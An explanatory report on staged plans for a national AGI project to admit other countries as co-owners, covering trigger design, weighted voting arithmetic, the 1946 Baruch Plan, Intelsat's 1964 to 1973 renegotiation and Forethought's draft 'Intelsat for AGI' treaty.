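# When a National AGI Project Would Admit Other Countries: Triggers in Staged Plans and Who Declares Them Met

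## What a staged plan is and what a trigger has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Several published proposals would have one country, usually the United States, lead a project to build it and bring in other countries as co-owners later. These are staged plans, in which one state or a small group starts and others join afterwards. Widening is the step at which new members join with ownership or votes.

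A staged plan that promises to admit other countries later has to define "later". If the leading state may decide for itself, on any grounds and at any time, that the moment has not yet come, its partners can never show that it has broken its promise. A workable plan therefore needs a trigger, which is the condition that must hold before widening, or talks on widening, can begin. It also needs a declaring body, which is the person, government, board or panel entitled to announce that the condition holds.

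Staged plans delay admitting other countries in an attempt to have the speed and secrecy of a small group first and the constraints of shared oversight afterwards. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that works on how societies might handle very advanced AI, compares a project that several governments oversee with one that the US government runs alone. Shared oversight would put more constraints on any single country, which lowers the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship, and it would have more legitimacy. It would also mean more bureaucracy, a greater chance of falling behind competitors, and more parties from whom a spy could steal secrets. Under a staged plan, the constraints are worth very little if they arrive after the leading state has used AGI to put itself beyond challenge.

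At the end of 2026, companies rather than governments build the most capable AI systems. The new models covered in Zvi's November newsletter *AI #195* came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No state runs an AGI project with foreign co-owners. President Trump has floated partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026), and the United States has signed an AI supply-chain declaration with nine partner countries (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026), but neither makes a foreign government a co-owner of an AGI project.

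The closest real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026 and that a consortium of states will own. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, the laboratory should start operations in the second quarter of 2027, and the consortium is to be open to further states. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a laboratory for frontier models, but the research directions that Libnanews lists are narrower than AGI: models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. EFAI also differs from a staged plan because no single state leads it with a promise to share later. It still illustrates the problem of admitting other countries, because Libnanews reports neither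 a condition that a new state would have to meet nor who would decide when one may join.

### Access, profits and votes

Writers on AGI projects use the word "sharing" for three arrangements that leave a partner country in very different positions.

Access is the right to use a model. Most developers sell it through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's machines. The developer can close that connection. A stronger form of access comes with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and TVN24's *Europejskie partnerstwo AI. W planach "wielki model fizyczny"* explains that users can then download such an "open-weight" model and run it on their own equipment. The developer can't take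 the copy back, but its holder has no say over what the developer trains next.

A share of profits gives a country money but no control. Only ownership with votes widens the project in the full sense, because it gives other countries a share in the decisions. Forethought's draft AGI treaty separates access, profits and votes. Countries outside the project could buy API access and receive a fraction of the profits, companies could buy non-voting shares, and only member countries would vote.

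Canada's dealings with Europe in October 2026 included both access and ownership, on a small scale. BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reported that Canadian researchers and businesses had gained the right to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. The day before, the Canadian government had announced a financial stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI company. The stake makes the government a part-owner, and its influence depends on the voting rights attached to the shares.

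A member country can have a vote that never changes a result. Under weighted voting, each member's votes follow its share of ownership, rather than each country having one vote. If country A holds 55 per cent of a project, B 20, C 15 and D 10, A decides everything alone by simple majority. A supermajority rule sets the threshold above one half. If the threshold is two thirds, A needs B or C, because D's support would take it only to 65 per cent. B, C and D together reach only 45. D owns a tenth of the project and may collect a tenth of the profits, but its vote never changes a result under either rule. A plan could therefore admit D and call it a full member while giving it only a share of the profits.

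The same arithmetic explains why a leading state might delay admitting others. If a new member, E, buys newly issued shares equal to a quarter of the existing total, A's holding falls from 55 per cent to 44 (55 parts in 125), and A can no longer win a simple-majority vote alone. Founding members are the states that join at the start and hold rights that later members lack. They can protect themselves against this loss of control by setting aside shares for later members on the first day, so that admissions dilute nobody, or by keeping a veto over major decisions.

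### The vocabulary of AI conditions

The definition of AGI matters once votes depend on it, and Forethought has published two. Its note on the best form of an international project counts a system as AGI when it can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than the people who do them, whatever their level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* instead requires performance equal to that of the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, with no test of cost. A system that equaled the best lawyers, chemists and programmers but cost twice as much per task would meet the second definition but not the first. If a project admits other countries only once it has AGI, that system would make a partner country a co-owner under the second definition and leave it outside under the first.

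An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast technological progress driven by AI that does AI research, with each better AI speeding up the research that produces the next. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that accelerates research could compress a hundred years of technological progress into a few years. Whether that will happen is uncertain, but a drafter who thinks it likely will want triggers that work within weeks.

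Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that a developer's chips perform in producing a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak rate of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and a hundred thousand chips would need just under four months. In practice it would take longer, because chips in a large training run work below their peak.

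Forethought's draft treaty would require members to get permission for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Libnanews reports that the seven EFAI governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years. On the same chips at peak rate, one year's contribution comes to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A single training run of 10^27 FLOP would therefore use nearly three years of the governments' contribution, not counting any computing time the industrial partners add.

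Compute appeals to people who draft rules because an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they run, before anyone has tested the finished model. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute, so Forethought leaves its threshold open to revision.

### The five parts of a trigger

A staged plan might promise, "Our allies will become co-owners once the system has proved safe." Before this promise can work as a trigger, its drafter has to settle the condition, the evidence for it, who declares it met, the consequence, and what happens if nobody makes that declaration.

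The condition is the state of affairs that has to hold. "Safe" is too vague, because it might mean that nobody can steal the model's weights, that the model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, or that it does not escape its operators' control. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Evidence means the tests, records and inspections that bear on the condition, and the right to see them. Governments outside the project cannot test a model they have no access to. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a risk-monitoring team, separate from the staff who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. This would keep engineers from assessing their own work. It would help the allies less, because a monitoring team inside a national project still answers to that nation's government.

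The declaring body decides whether the evidence meets the trigger's condition. A condition may hold for months before anyone announces it, and under most wordings the legal effect follows the announcement. Choosing the body is awkward because the leading state knows the most about the system but stands to lose votes by declaring the condition met, while the allies would gain votes but know the least. An outside panel of experts avoids the worst of this problem, but its judgment still depends on who appoints it and who decides which files it may read.

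A trigger also has to specify who gets what once it is declared met, and how soon. A declaration might transfer shares at once, or it might only open talks. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposed convention of the second kind, in which crossing a capability threshold would start a one-month pause in US frontier development and a round of treaty drafting. An obligation to negotiate is weaker than an obligation to admit, and negotiations take time. According to Forethought, Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began talks on its definitive agreements in 1969, and they took effect in 1973. If AI compressed a century of progress into a few years, most of that progress could happen before talks of that length ended.

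Last, the drafter has to say what happens if nobody declares the trigger met. Whoever is already in charge normally benefits when no declaration is made, so a declaring body could block the next stage by not meeting, even though nobody voted to give it a veto. The usual remedy is a fallback date, when the next stage begins even without a declaration. Forethought's draft treaty includes one, in 2045.

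With all five parts in place, the invented promise might read: "If an outside team has tried for a year to make the model evade its operators and has failed, as shown by test logs open to every allied government, and if five of the seven scientists on the review panel certify this, each ally may buy 5 per cent of the voting shares within ninety days. If the panel has certified nothing by 2035, the sale opens anyway." People could still dispute most of the terms, including whether a year is long enough and who picks the seven scientists, but if the leading state broke the promise, an ally could now point to the clause it had broken.

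### Four kinds of condition

The conditions in published plans are of four kinds. An invented example of each:

- Capability: "Allies may buy voting shares once a model can do the work of the project's own research staff."
- Safety: "Allies may buy voting shares once outside testers have failed for a year to make the model evade its operators."
- Date: "Allies may buy voting shares from 1 January 2032."
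- Geopolitical event: "Allies may buy voting shares once China has signed a treaty that limits training runs."

Triggers differ in how much judgement they require. Anyone can tell when a date has passed, so a date hardly needs a body to declare it met, though the technology may arrive years earlier or later. A treaty signature is also public, but a rival's compliance is harder to see, and the leading state's intelligence services would hold much of the evidence. Capability and safety conditions both depend on tests. A model shows capability by succeeding at a task, while showing safety requires testers to establish that the model will not do something, including in situations they haven't thought of.

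A plan can also combine conditions. If it joins two conditions with "or", widening begins when the declaring body first announces that either one holds. If it joins them with "and", widening begins only once the body has announced that both hold, so it never begins if one condition is never met. A fallback date is a date condition joined to the others by "or".

That works better for capability than for safety. In the invented promise, the sale opens in 2035 even if the model keeps evading its operators, so the allies would buy into a project that has failed its own test. A leading state could reasonably object that such a project should not also have to deal with new owners and their demands. The allies could answer that they need a vote most when the project is unsafe.

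## The Baruch Plan of 1946: American atomic secrets in exchange for working controls

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb once a system of international control was working. The offer's drafters faced the same questions as anyone who writes a trigger, and they were fairly exact about what the United States would hand over but much less so about what had to work first and who would declare that it did.

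Under the plan, a new United Nations agency would have taken over American mines, plants and weapons research in stages, and set up similar plants in other countries. This was not widening in the usual sense, because no foreign government would have bought a share in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

American officials disagreed about the stages before negotiating them abroad. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed a staged process in November 1945, in which the United States would share scientific information first and give up its bombs last. A State Department version in December let one stage begin before the previous one had finished. Secretary of State James Byrnes then left key passages on stages out of the proposal he took to Moscow that month. President Truman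 was upset, and Byrnes had to put the passages back. In Moscow, Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946.

### What an international authority would own

Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position for the Commission. The committee passed the work to five consultants, with David Lilienthal as chairman. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. If each country kept its own atomic industry, an inspector would have to work out whether a lawful mine or reactor served an unlawful purpose.

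They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. It would also run the refineries and the plants that produce bomb material, and do research on explosives. A uranium mine run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. Governments and companies could still run research reactors and, later, power stations under licence.

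The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries. It could not defend them against their host countries, but a government that seized the plants on its soil would know that its rivals could seize the plants on theirs.

The American contribution would have come in roughly this order:

| When | What the United States discloses | What passes to the Authority |
|---|---|---|
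| During talks on the plan | Theory that delegates need in order to judge the proposals | Nothing |
| Once governments have ratified a charter and the Authority exists | Most of the remaining science, and everything that bears on raw materials | Control of uranium and thorium supplies |
| Once the Authority is ready for industrial production | Engineering know-how | Production plants, such as those at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
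| Once the Authority is ready for research on explosives | How to build the bomb | Control of explosives, with the timing for existing bombs left to negotiation |

Acheson's committee estimated that even the first disclosure might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Barnard and colleagues fixed the place of only one transfer in the order, control of raw materials, which they called "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". They left most of the remaining order to diplomats because they thought it would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether the plan could work.

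### Who would say that a stage was complete

Barnard and colleagues expected the charter to fix the sequence of steps, and sketched several ways of moving from one to the next. The charter could bar a step until a certain number of years had passed, or until the Authority's work on raw materials had become effective enough. It could also require the Authority to "certify that it is in satisfactory control of the raw materials situation" before it took on other functions. Under this last option, an international staff would have declared the condition met, and it would have had its own reason to certify early, since it could not expand until it had done so.

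The halt to bomb production, the point that mattered most to other countries, followed a different rule. In the letter that precedes the consultants' text, Acheson's committee wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when talks began, or even when the Authority opened. The United States would have to stop at some stage, but the decision on when belonged to "our government under its constitutional processes".

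Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present a plan. Baruch moved mining and refining back towards private industry and added punishments for violators. He was also firmer than Acheson's committee about the bombs. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that once an adequate system of control was in "effective operation", with penalties in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty laid down, and ensure that the Authority had full know-how for producing atomic energy.

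Baruch wanted the stages "specifically fixed in the charter", or some other means of transition written into it. But he didn't say how to measure "adequate" or who would judge it. He also made the whole offer "subject of course to our constitutional processes".

With that phrase, Baruch may only have been reminding the delegates that the treaty had to be ratified first, which required the Senate's consent. After ratification, the charter's schedule would have bound the United States like everyone else. The committee's letter is harder to read that way, because it leaves when the United States would make its last bomb to a later decision that would weigh "all the facts of the world situation". Neither text set a fallback date or included a clause the Soviet Union could cite if Washington concluded, year after year, that the controls were not yet adequate.

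### Gromyko's plan: the ban before the controls

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. Governments would first sign a convention against making, holding or using atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of it taking effect. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, Gromyko wanted governments to consider enforcement only after the convention took effect. Two committees under the Security Council would then handle information exchange and compliance.

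Gromyko asked why any country should keep stockpiling bombs if all agreed that atomic energy should serve only the good of mankind. According to the press account *Soviet's Proposal* (Papers Past), the Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. At the end of July, *Atomic Energy Control* (N.Z. Press Association) reported Gromyko's view that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated" and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. He did accept that the Security Council might impose sanctions on a violator.

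### What each side stood to lose

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and reveal its uranium and thorium while the United States went on making bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would have kept its weapons and gained a survey of Soviet resources. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States gave up little in the early stages and could abandon the process with little loss.

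Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. The Soviet Union, he argued, could bargain only with what the United States did not know about its atomic research and its ores, and Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. The consultants had presented the same feature as a merit, assuring American readers that if the effort failed during the transition, the United States "will at all times be in a favorable position".

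The order of steps the United States proposed carried some risk for it too. Baruch thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the Authority's plants after the basic information had spread.

The order of steps the Soviet Union proposed put more of the risk on the United States. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before any working inspection could show that the Soviet Union was not building its own. American engineers would still have known how to make more, so the loss would not have been permanent. But many officials in Washington believed that the bomb made up for an army too small to defend Western Europe, and they would have had to give up that protection in exchange for a signed promise.

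A more balanced timetable would have eased some of this, but inspection would have been a problem whatever the order of the steps. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence. They wrote with AI in mind, and they expect AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because outsiders can detect nuclear tests and can control the supply of nuclear material with relatively little disruption to industry.

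### The dispute over the veto

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a UN decision to punish a violator. Baruch insisted on "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but Gromyko refused to give up the veto.

Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's fight over the veto had little practical value. If a great power broke the treaty and started to build bombs, the other signatories could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, and no vote at the United Nations would stop them. Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by making so much of the veto in public.

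The critics were probably right about a major violation. The veto would have mattered more in smaller disputes, such as whether a country had obstructed a survey team, because a majority might order penalties even though nobody would go to war. The Soviet Union had reason to expect to lose such votes. On the day Gromyko presented his draft, representatives of other governments announced their approval of Baruch's plan, according to Smith (1946), a telegram from the US embassy in Moscow.

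The dispute was about punishment and did not settle who would certify that one stage was complete and the next could start. If the Security Council had made that decision with the veto intact, either the United States or the Soviet Union could have halted the plan at any step. Without the veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have decided when the United States had to disarm.

### The vote and what followed

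By December the Soviet delegation had largely stopped taking part. Gromyko withdrew from the discussion on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study, according to the press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On 27 December the Polish delegate argued that resolutions were of no benefit until the permanent members of the Security Council agreed on principle, according to the Commission's report (United Nations, 1946).

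On 30 December the Commission approved the essentials of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority could not put the plan into effect, because its recommendations went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. A control system without the Soviet Union would have left out the country it was chiefly meant for.

Talks dragged on until the United States proposed suspending the Commission's work. In the Security Council debate, the Ukrainian delegate Manuilsky called the proposal an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

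### Whether a different order could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, regards Baruch's plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. On that view, the stages were made lopsided to invite a refusal. Gregg Herken, whose history of the period Zaidi and Dafoe rely on heavily, gives more weight to confusion and personality, including Baruch's wish not to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. If Herken is right, a better negotiator might at least have produced a fairer plan.

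Under a fairer plan, the United States could have declared its stockpile and ores while the Soviet Union declared its ores, and the charter could have set a date for the last American bomb. Those changes would have met most of Wallace's objection. But Washington would have found them hard to accept, because the size of the stockpile was so secret that in January 1946 one group of military planners assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven.

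Stalin probably would not have accepted even this. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and that he opposed foreign inspection on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. The Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* are weaker evidence for the same view. They indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

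Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than it needed. They think an agreement would have required a very different history, such as one in which the Soviet Union was content with junior status or the two powers had equal forces. They also caution that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American, and that this is a single case.

The order of the stages is therefore a good explanation for why Moscow rejected this plan, but not for why no plan succeeded. The two causes are hard to separate completely, since the order mattered so much only because each government expected the other to stop halfway. A Soviet proposal of January 1952 offers a partial test. It called for the ban and international control to take effect at the same time, which removed the dispute over which came first. It also denied inspectors any right to interfere in a country's domestic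 affairs, and the two sides still did not agree. By then, however, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to trade.

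## Intelsat, 1964 to 1973: a renegotiation fixed in advance

In August 1964, eighteen years after Baruch's speech, the United States again led an international project on terms that suited it, but this time it committed to reopening those terms by early 1969. The project was Intelsat, a consortium that built and ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, and Forethought modelled its draft AGI treaty on it. The United States opened the talks on time and gave up its majority under the agreement that took effect in 1973.

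Intelsat differs from a staged plan in one respect. Any member state of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that allocates radio frequencies, could apply to buy a share from the start. Membership therefore began to widen at once, but the United States put off sharing control.

### Why the United States wanted interim terms

By 1961 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a system that reached poor countries as well as rich ones, to help the United States win poor countries' goodwill in its competition with the Soviet Union. According to Forethought, officials expected that AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, would otherwise own the network and serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications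 Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with three presidential appointees on its board of fifteen, to set up a global system with other nations.

American officials were in a hurry, partly because telephone companies planned to lay new Atlantic cables by 1966, which could have taken customers from the satellites. The officials negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They kept the talks out of the United Nations, where they expected poorer countries to ask for one vote per nation and the Soviet Union to cause delay.

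The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted a chance to bargain again when they were stronger. The American negotiators expected to have to make promises about the definitive arrangements in exchange for control of the interim ones, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

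They cared most about the early decisions, above all the type of satellite. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so a simple and fairly cheap ground station can use it. AT&T's lower satellites would have moved across the sky and needed much more expensive stations, which few poor countries could have afforded. Once the consortium had built a geostationary system, a later loss of votes would not undo that choice.

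### The voting rules

Under the interim agreement, each member's quota set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes on a governing committee. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent. The annex printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0, and the nineteen quotas listed there add up to 100. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent in total, and the other members' quotas would shrink proportionally.

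The higher figure, 61.0 per cent, also fits the minimum share of 50.5 per cent that Forethought reports. No clause guaranteed this minimum, but it follows roughly from the cap on newcomers, since 61.0 × 0.83 is 50.6. Starting from 60.1 per cent, the United States could have fallen to 49.9 per cent and lost its majority.

| Members | Votes in August 1964 (%) | Votes if newcomers took the full 17% |
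|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone, provided that members with at least 8.5 other votes attended. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the price of service and the financial terms for new members.

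In 1964 that meant 73.5 votes. The United States needed 12.5 of them from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so some European countries had to agree. The other eighteen countries together had 39 votes, so they could not pass anything without the United States.

If the committee had not decided within sixty days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 for the choice of satellite and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to reach global coverage. Canada's 3.75, Australia's 2.75 and Japan's 2.0 add up to exactly 8.5. The United States had insisted on bringing these three countries into the talks as a counterweight to Europe. A united Europe could therefore delay building the system by two months but not prevent it.

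New members could have weakened Europe further. If they had taken up their full 17 per cent and formed the groups small countries needed to get a seat on the committee, the United States could have got the 12.5 votes it needed without any European support. In practice, according to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

### A milestone with a latest date

Article IX of the interim agreement set deadlines for the renegotiation. The committee had to send every government a report on permanent arrangements within a year of the "initial global system" starting to operate, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970.

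The trigger combined a capability condition with a fallback date, and the earlier deadline would apply. The agreement scheduled basic global coverage for the latter part of 1967. On that schedule, the report would have been due in late 1968, so the two deadlines were only weeks or months apart when the negotiators wrote them.

According to COMSAT's chronology of its first ten years, the system reached full global coverage in 1969, later than planned. The committee delivered its report in December 1968, before the system covered the world and just before the clause's final deadline. If the clause had contained only the milestone, the report might not have been due until 1970.

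The date also meant that nobody could delay the report past 1 January 1969 by disputing whether the milestone had been reached. The agreement neither defined the "initial global system" nor named anyone to declare it operational. COMSAT, which managed the system and cast the American majority on the committee, could have maintained for some time that the network was incomplete, while the Europeans replied that a partial network counted.

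Article IX also limited how far the United States could shape the outcome beforehand. The United States had enough votes to approve the report's text alone, since the report was not among the fourteen matters with a higher threshold, but the report had to be "fully representative of all shades of opinion". The permanent arrangements had to protect members' investments, stay open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and give all members a chance to help set general policy.

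These provisions guaranteed a conference but not an agreement. The interim terms stayed in force until a new agreement replaced them, so a deadlock would have preserved the U.S. majority and COMSAT's role as manager. The U.S. Delegation (1969) noted that the 1964 texts also did not specify how many members had to sign the new agreement before it replaced the old one.

### Twenty-seven months of talks

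The U.S. government submitted its position, *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967), to the committee in October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, within the three months that Article IX allowed.

Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, thought one meeting would be enough, and President Nixon thought the delegates could finish by the end of the year. They needed 27 months, as Abbott Washburn, who took over the delegation in December 1969, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

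Intelsat had 69 members by then, and many of them wanted an international organisation to replace one run by an American company, COMSAT. Washburn called this the central issue and thought it was one reason the talks took so long. The other delegations wanted an international staff to take over from COMSAT quickly. Europe also wanted the right to launch its own regional satellites, while the United States wanted a single global system.

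Separately, according to a U.S. government paper from before the conference, small countries kept asking for more than token membership, and Washington responded by raising its proposed minimum share to 0.05 per cent. It also suggested letting any five members jointly hold a seat on the new governing board.

Japan and Australia proposed a package of compromises in 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft. The final conference began on 14 April 1971 and approved the texts in May. Governments could sign them from 20 August.

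The new agreement filled the gap that the U.S. Delegation had noticed. It would take effect sixty days after two thirds of the interim members had accepted it, provided those members also held two thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so it could have blocked the change by not ratifying.

The agreement also had to take effect within eighteen months of opening for signature, or not at all. It entered into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before that deadline and more than three years after the target date. The United States kept its favourable terms throughout the delay.

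### What changed in 1973

The definitive text, in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), tied votes on a new Board of Governors to each member's use of the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally.

The Board could decide a question of substance with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block a decision under the second rule. Under the interim terms, it had been able to block any decision alone. The agreement also created an Assembly in which each state had one vote, though the Board kept control of building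 and running the satellites.

COMSAT lost the management more slowly. Its management contract ran for six years from the date the agreement took effect and expired in February 1979. The Board had to start a study of permanent management within one year and report on it within four, and the Assembly had to choose a structure within five. An international Director General would take charge by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of its contract. Because the contract had a fixed end date, COMSAT's term could end without anyone having to declare the international staff ready.

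The United States kept several advantages. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington. The 40 per cent limit applied to votes, not investment, so the United States could own a larger share and receive the returns on it. The Director General also had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, which gave COMSAT a chance of further business after 1979.

The members settled on a duty to consult about regional satellites. A country that wanted a separate international system had to ask the Assembly whether that system would interfere with Intelsat's satellites or do Intelsat significant economic harm. The Assembly could only make recommendations. Washburn said the delegates had argued for a long time over whether to sanction countries that ignored its findings, and had decided not to.

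### Why the United States kept its promise

By 1969 the United States had obtained most of what it wanted from the interim period. Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, and AT&T had not built its rival network. The Soviet Union's own system, Intersputnik, did not appear until 1971 and stayed small. A longer interim period would have preserved American control, but the most important early decisions had already been made.

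Breaking the promise would also have been conspicuous, because Article IX required the United States to call the conference and specified when. If it had refused, its partners could have pointed to the clause, and it would have lost some of the goodwill it had set up Intelsat to win. When the delegates finished in 1971, Nixon thanked them at the closing session and, in the text published by the American Presidency Project, credited them with creating a chance to close the world's "information gap".

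The United States also needed its partners' continued co-operation. An international call requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments decided whether anyone could build one on their territory. Each nation also had one vote in the body that allocated radio frequencies, and any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. None of this gave other countries the power to build a rival system, but a global network with few partners would have been worth much less.

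According to Washburn, another reason was that COMSAT's managers saw membership growing, from 69 countries to 79 during the talks alone, and accepted that the organisation had to change. Washburn was an American official speaking fourteen years later. He was sympathetic to COMSAT and had once bought its shares for his daughter. His account also shows that the company made concessions reluctantly. John Johnson, its main representative, fought hard for its position, and one dispute within the American delegation went as far as the White House.

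The concessions were easier for the United States to make because military and civilian traffic could run on separate satellites. The American armed forces had their own for classified traffic, and the agreement exempted systems built solely for national security. Foreign governments therefore gained votes over a telephone and television network but not over American military communications.

Control of rockets gave the United States another protection that did not depend on votes. According to Forethought, a 1965 White House memorandum prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. Europe had no working rocket of its own that could launch geostationary communications satellites until Ariane in 1979. An American memo released by the National Archives, written while officials were debating regional systems, called launch services "the one area where the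 United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat.

Washington later loosened this control too. In correspondence published by the U.S. State Department, it offered to launch European satellites if Intelsat made no negative finding against them, even if the United States had voted for such a finding. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974.

The delay also mattered less than it might have. The interim terms lasted eight and a half years, including three past the target date. The votes that other countries gained in 1973 were still valuable, because Intelsat kept ordering new satellites and no member had used the delay to gain a permanent lead.

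The bargain also depended on both sides expecting in 1964 that the American lead would shrink. The United States gave up influence it thought it would partly lose anyway, in exchange for control while its lead was greatest. Forethought acknowledges that a leading state might be less willing to make that exchange over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

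## The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI"

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, drafted a plain-English treaty on AGI modelled on Intelsat's interim and definitive agreements. The draft is an appendix to Forethought's January 2026 note on international projects. The treaty would create an intergovernmental organisation, "Intelsat for AGI", to build AGI and eventually superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

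MacAskill presents the note as unfinished work from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base". He included them anyway so that readers could find the faults, and so that a worked-out version would exist if political opinion suddenly changed. Some gaps in the draft may therefore be oversights rather than choices.

### Who joins, and in what order

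MacAskill expects campaigning inside the United States to prompt the US government to open talks. A small group of other democracies would form a coalition before the talks and reach an agreement with the United States together. He thinks a small group would agree faster, as with Intelsat in 1964, and that a coalition would bargain harder and check American power better than its members could separately.

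The treaty would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips and could withhold what they supply.

Taiwan is essential to that supply chain too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan could buy equity later under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for chip factories.

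Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could then become non-founding members by buying equity and accepting the rules. The draft invites China by name. MacAskill did not make China a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. The organisation would sell the equity in stages to finance successive training runs.

Admission therefore does not depend on a trigger: a country that will invest and follow the rules gets in unless the members exclude it by a two-thirds vote. But the United States could apparently keep applicants waiting by not opening the next equity sale, because it has a simple majority alone and MacAskill does not list the timing of sales among the decisions that need two thirds.

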